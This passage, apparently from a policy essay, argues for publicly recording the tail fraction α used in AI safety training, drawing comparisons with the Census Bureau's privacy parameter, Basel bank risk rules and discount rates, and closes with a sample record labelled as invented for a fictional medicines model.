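For any given ε, there is a mathematically proven limit on how much a result can reveal, whatever an attacker knows. AI training has no equivalent guarantee linking α to the number of harmful answers a language model gives, and two models trained at α = 0.1 can have very different failure rates. A registry of tail settings would therefore have to include test results, which matter less for a registry of ε.

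### How the Census Bureau chose its number

The US Census Bureau's handling of the 2020 census is the best example of an organisation treating such a setting as a policy. In April 2021, the bureau released two sets of test data, at ε = 12.2 and ε = 4.5. People who use census data had until 28 May to comment, according to the bureau's *New Disclosure Avoidance System Update Meets or Exceeds Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). The final decision belonged to a committee that, according to the bureau's *New DAS Phase*, consisted solely of senior career executives.

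On 9 June, the Census Bureau (2021) announced that the committee had chosen an ε of 19.61. The committee had raised the value mainly because users wanted more accurate figures on race, ethnicity and small places. The bureau listed the complaints that had led to changes, reported that it had refused a request for nearly perfect accuracy in individual blocks, and promised to release its code. The announcement lacked only one of the six elements of a policy, a date for reviewing the value.

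Alabama sued to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy on the redistricting data at all. The demographer Steven Ruggles said that an ε of 19.61 was too high to offer much privacy, according to the Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool*. He had a point about the formal guarantee, because the multiplier e^ε is about 330 million at 19.61, compared with about 200,000 at 12.2. These are upper limits, though, and the real loss of privacy may be far smaller.

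The bureau asked for comments from data users, who benefit from accuracy, and then changed the number in their favour. People whose answers the noise protects had little reason to download the test data and analyse it. A consultation on α could be lopsided in the same way. Users notice when a model refuses their questions and can complain, but few people know that a rare harmful answer might one day hurt them.

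Openness did not protect the policy either. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the bureau, ordered that "Noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product" (quoted by Desfontaines in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*). Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, argues that the order served political interests and will lead to less useful statistics, weaker privacy or both. The order should not be blamed on the publication of ε, because it also bans swapping, an older method of exchanging details between records, and the bureau had always kept the settings for that method secret. The order covers only the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, not NIST, which belongs to the same department.

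### A tail fraction for banks

Bank regulators are unusual in having set a tail fraction for a whole industry. From 1996, the Basel Committee's international rules let banks measure trading risk by value at risk at 99%, the quantile at α = 0.01. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the committee concluded that this measure missed the most extreme losses. It began consulting on a replacement in 2012, and its 2016 standard uses expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, at 97.5%, or α = 0.025.

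Suppose two banks each face 1,000 equally likely outcomes. Both lose nothing in 975 of them and $10 million in 15. In the other ten, the first bank loses $11 million and the second loses $100 million. Value at risk at 99% is $10 million for both. Expected shortfall at 97.5%, the average loss over the worst 25 outcomes, is $10.4 million for the first bank and $46 million for the second.

The committee raised α from 0.01 to 0.025 but also changed the measure, so the requirement hardly changed for ordinary risks. If losses follow a bell curve, the old measure equals 2.33 standard deviations and the new one 2.34. The new requirement is stricter when extreme losses are more common than a bell curve predicts. Someone who saw only the higher α might think the committee had relaxed the rule, so a record that gives α without naming the measure can mislead people about the direction of a change.

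Banks also have to test their risk models against actual results. If the model is accurate, a trading desk's losses should exceed its 99% value at risk on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. If they exceed it more than 12 times, the desk loses permission to use its own model to calculate capital. The committee kept value at risk for these tests because counting the days when losses exceed a threshold is much simpler than checking an average of rare losses.

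AI developers lack most of what makes the Basel rule work. They have no common unit of loss, and they may never find out that somebody followed a dangerous answer, whereas banks learn their losses every day. The rule specifies how banks measure risk but lets them decide how to trade, so the closest equivalent for AI would be a requirement to report the average harm of the worst 2.5% of responses, whatever α the developer used in training.

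### Discount rates and distributional weights

Governments that compare a project's costs and benefits have to choose a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. A benefit of $1 million in 50 years is worth about $372,000 today at 2%, $228,000 at 3% and $34,000 at 7%. The choice of rate can therefore determine whether a flood barrier or a climate policy appears worthwhile.

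In 2003, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to calculate results using discount rates of both 3% and 7%. After public comment, it replaced these with a main rate of 2% in November 2023. A new administration ordered a return to the 2003 guidance in January 2025. Publishing the rate and its reasons let anyone see what had changed and recalculate the results, though it did not produce agreement.

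The UK Treasury's 2022 guidance separates facts from values more clearly. Its standard discount rate of 3.5% consists of 1.5% for impatience and the risk of catastrophe, plus expected economic growth of 2% multiplied by 1. That multiplier reflects how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. Readers can therefore dispute the growth forecast, which is a factual question, separately from the allowance for impatience, which is an ethical one. A justification for α could likewise separate an estimate of how many severe errors a lower value prevents from a judgment about how many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent each error.

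Some guidance also lets analysts give more weight to benefits for poorer people. These distributional weights follow a simple formula:

weight = (median income / the person's income)^e

The UK guidance uses e = 1.3, and the withdrawn US guidance of 2023 used 1.4. At 1.4, an extra dollar counts 2.6 times as much for someone on half the median income as for someone on the median, and 0.38 times as much for someone on twice the median. The exponent e, like the tilt t in a tilted loss, can reflect either priority for the worse off or a belief that money matters more to them. But income is measured in the same unit for everybody, so analysts can agree on who is worse off even if they disagree about the weight.

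The 2003 practice of reporting results at two discount rates would suit tail settings well. If results are similar at α = 0.1 and α = 0.3, readers needn't worry much about the choice. But adding a second α is harder than adding a second discount rate, because it usually requires training another model rather than editing a spreadsheet.

| | Census ε | Basel tail fraction | Discount rate | α in AI training |
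|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | Committee of officials | International committee, then national regulators | Finance ministry or budget office | Usually researchers or engineers |
| Unit | Change in probability, per person protected | Money | Money | Loss or reward, on a scale that varies between models |
| How outsiders can test it | Check the proof and the code | Compare forecasts with daily losses, if they are regulators | Recalculate | Test the model, or retrain it if they have the data and code |

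### The case for a record, and the replies

Documenting the setting gives someone a reason to notice when it changes. For example, a smaller batch can raise the actual tail fraction without anybody deciding to make the training less cautious. If a named person has to approve a new entry whenever the value changes, the engineer has to tell that person about the change, and an investigator can later find out who knew.

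Records also let outsiders compare settings and object to them, which they can't do if the number exists only in a configuration file. A hospital choosing between two medical assistants could ask why one supplier trained on the worst tenth of responses and the other on the average. A patients' group could argue that a setting puts too much of the burden on people with unusual conditions.

Critics can rightly object that readers would learn almost nothing from α alone. The documentation should therefore also include the unit, the measure, the schedule and some evidence that the setting changed the model, and the complete entry would still fit on one page.

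A more practical difficulty is that a large training run has dozens of settings, and engineers have little time to explain them all. One participant in the study said he would probably add an entry if he could do it by snapping his fingers, but otherwise had better things to do. Developers can reduce the work by recording only settings that meet a clear test, such as the one proposed below. They can also generate part of each entry from the training code, which already contains the setting's value, the batch size and the date.

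Disclosure might help attackers, depending on what the developer discloses. The Census Bureau could publish ε because differential privacy works even when an attacker knows the method. The Bureau's *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data* explains that the settings for swapping had to stay secret because revealing them would have undermined the protection. A tail fraction is more like ε, since an attacker who knows that α was 0.1 still doesn't know which prompt will break the model. A list of the attacks used in adversarial training is more like the swapping settings, because attackers can use it to see what the developer left out. The developer can publish α and keep the list private.

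Competition is a weaker reason to keep the setting secret. A rival could learn more by trying five tail fractions on a small model than by reading a single published value. Details that are expensive to work out, such as how a company built its reward model, deserve more protection, but a record of the tail setting can leave them out.

Fear of blame may be the biggest obstacle to documentation. Some of the practitioners worried that critics or regulators would use their disclosures against them. If a developer writes that it accepted nine severe errors in 10,000 answers, a claimant's lawyer could later quote that statement. But omitting it wouldn't prevent the errors, and the developer would find it harder to show that it had considered them and had a reason for its choice. Regulators could reduce the fear by treating an honest record as evidence of care, but a developer should still be liable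 for a reckless choice that it documented.

A registry could also spread bad choices. Two participants pointed out that people copy whatever is popular, and one imagined a team justifying a choice by saying everyone else had made it. But engineers already copy library defaults without a registry. If entries include reasons, an engineer can at least learn what a popular value was meant for.

The most serious objection is that measured performance matters more than the setting. A model trained on the plain average with good data can be safer than one trained at α = 0.1 with a poor reward model, and the people a model harms don't care which α was used to train it. A regulator that could obtain only the setting or good tests of the worst outcomes should choose the tests, as the Basel rules do.

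Tests can miss rare errors, however. If 10,000 test answers contain no severe error, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000. Test results also don't show which alternatives the developer rejected. A company might report a low rate of harmful answers without mentioning that another setting would have halved that rate with a small increase in refusals. That comparison is the most valuable part of a record, and making it requires both the settings and their results.

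### Which settings deserve a record

A developer could apply this test to any setting, whether or not it has "tail" in its name:

1. Within the range of values that the developer seriously considered, does changing the setting alter who gets bad outcomes, or how bad they are, by more than the variation between repeated runs?
2. Do some people or uses do better at one value and others at another?
3. Could the bad outcomes cause real harm?

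If the answer to all three questions is yes, the setting should be documented. A learning rate that makes the model better for everybody doesn't qualify, because it involves no trade-off. Judging by the figures, the tail fraction in Liu and colleagues' safety experiment does qualify, because lowering it clearly improved the worst responses and made the more typical ones slightly worse. For the film review tail setting, the answer to the second question is at best a weak yes, and the answer to the third is no.

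The test also applies to settings that few people would think to document. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with group DRO, accuracy on the worst-served group of photographs depended heavily on the penalty on large parameters. If the photographs had been medical scans and the larger groups had lost accuracy, the size of that penalty would have needed documenting as much as any tail fraction. The batch size in top-k training also needs documenting, because it helps determine α.

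Developers would have to train several models to apply the test properly, which is expensive for large models. They could use smaller versions, though the effect may differ with size. They also have an incentive to find no trade-off, so they should keep the test results even when they find none. If nobody has tried another value, the entry should be "not tested", even if the current setting is the plain average.

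### Who should be able to read it

| Type of record | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Engineers can be candid about doubts and failures | Outsiders can't object, and the company can ignore it |
| Confidential filing | A regulator can compare companies and demand explanations | The public has to trust the regulator |
| Publication | Customers and affected people can challenge the choice | Companies may write vaguely to avoid blame |

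These options work best together. A developer could keep a full internal record of every setting that passes the test, and a regulator could request it, as the EU's AI Act may already allow. The developer could also publish a shorter version with the value, the unit, the reason and the main effects. If only the company's staff use the model, the internal record may be enough. The case for publication is much stronger when a model gives medical advice to millions of people, because most of those who bear the risk have no other way to learn about it.

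Even a published record is only a statement by the developer. The NIST draft addresses this by showing the basis for each claim, such as a peer-reviewed paper or a statement from an authorised employee. It also lets the editorial board mark entries that need updating. A registry of tail settings would need both features, since a company might retrain its model every few months.

### A sample record

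The company, the model and all the figures in this example are invented. The model answers questions about medicines.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and stage | Marram 8B, safety training, run 14 |
| Objective | Maximise CVaR of the reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model |
| Unit | Single responses, ranked across all prompts in a batch |
| Tail fraction | α = 0.1 (the 50 lowest-scoring of 500 responses) |
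| Schedule | Whole batch for 100 updates, steady reduction to 10% by update 600, then 10% until update 1,000. Average over the run: about 42% |
| Alternatives tried | α = 1, 0.3 and 0.03, with three runs at each value |
| Reason | A panel of 12 patients, carers and pharmacists judged that preventing one severe error is worth up to 50 needless refusals |
| Who bears the cost | People with harmless questions that sound dangerous. Refusals rose most for carers asking about strong painkillers, from 6% at α = 1 to 19% |
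| Known gaps | The test can't reliably detect errors rarer than one in 10,000. All test questions were in English |
| Approved by | Ruth Halloran, head of clinical safety, 14 September 2026 |
| Review | 15 March 2027, or earlier if the batch size, reward model or filters change |
| Objections | Public form on the product page. The head of clinical safety replies within 30 days and publishes any change |

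Pharmacists judged the answers to 10,000 ordinary questions from each run. The record includes their average results:

| α | Severe errors per 10,000 questions | Harmless questions refused per 10,000 | Average helpfulness of answers, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 200 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 260 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 410 | 4.2 |
| 0.03 | 8 | 750 | 4.0 |

Readers can check the reason against these figures. Lowering α from 0.3 to 0.1 prevents nine severe errors and adds 150 refusals, or about 17 refusals for each error prevented, which is within the panel's limit of 50. Lowering it further to 0.03 prevents one more error and adds 340 refusals. With three runs at each value, that one-error difference could easily be due to chance.

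The company could publish all of this without helping an attacker. The company might prefer to leave out the figure for carers, which is the least flattering part of the record and the most useful to outsiders. A charity for dying people could use that figure, without knowing what CVaR is, to argue that the panel had too few carers or that the company should train separately on questions about painkillers.
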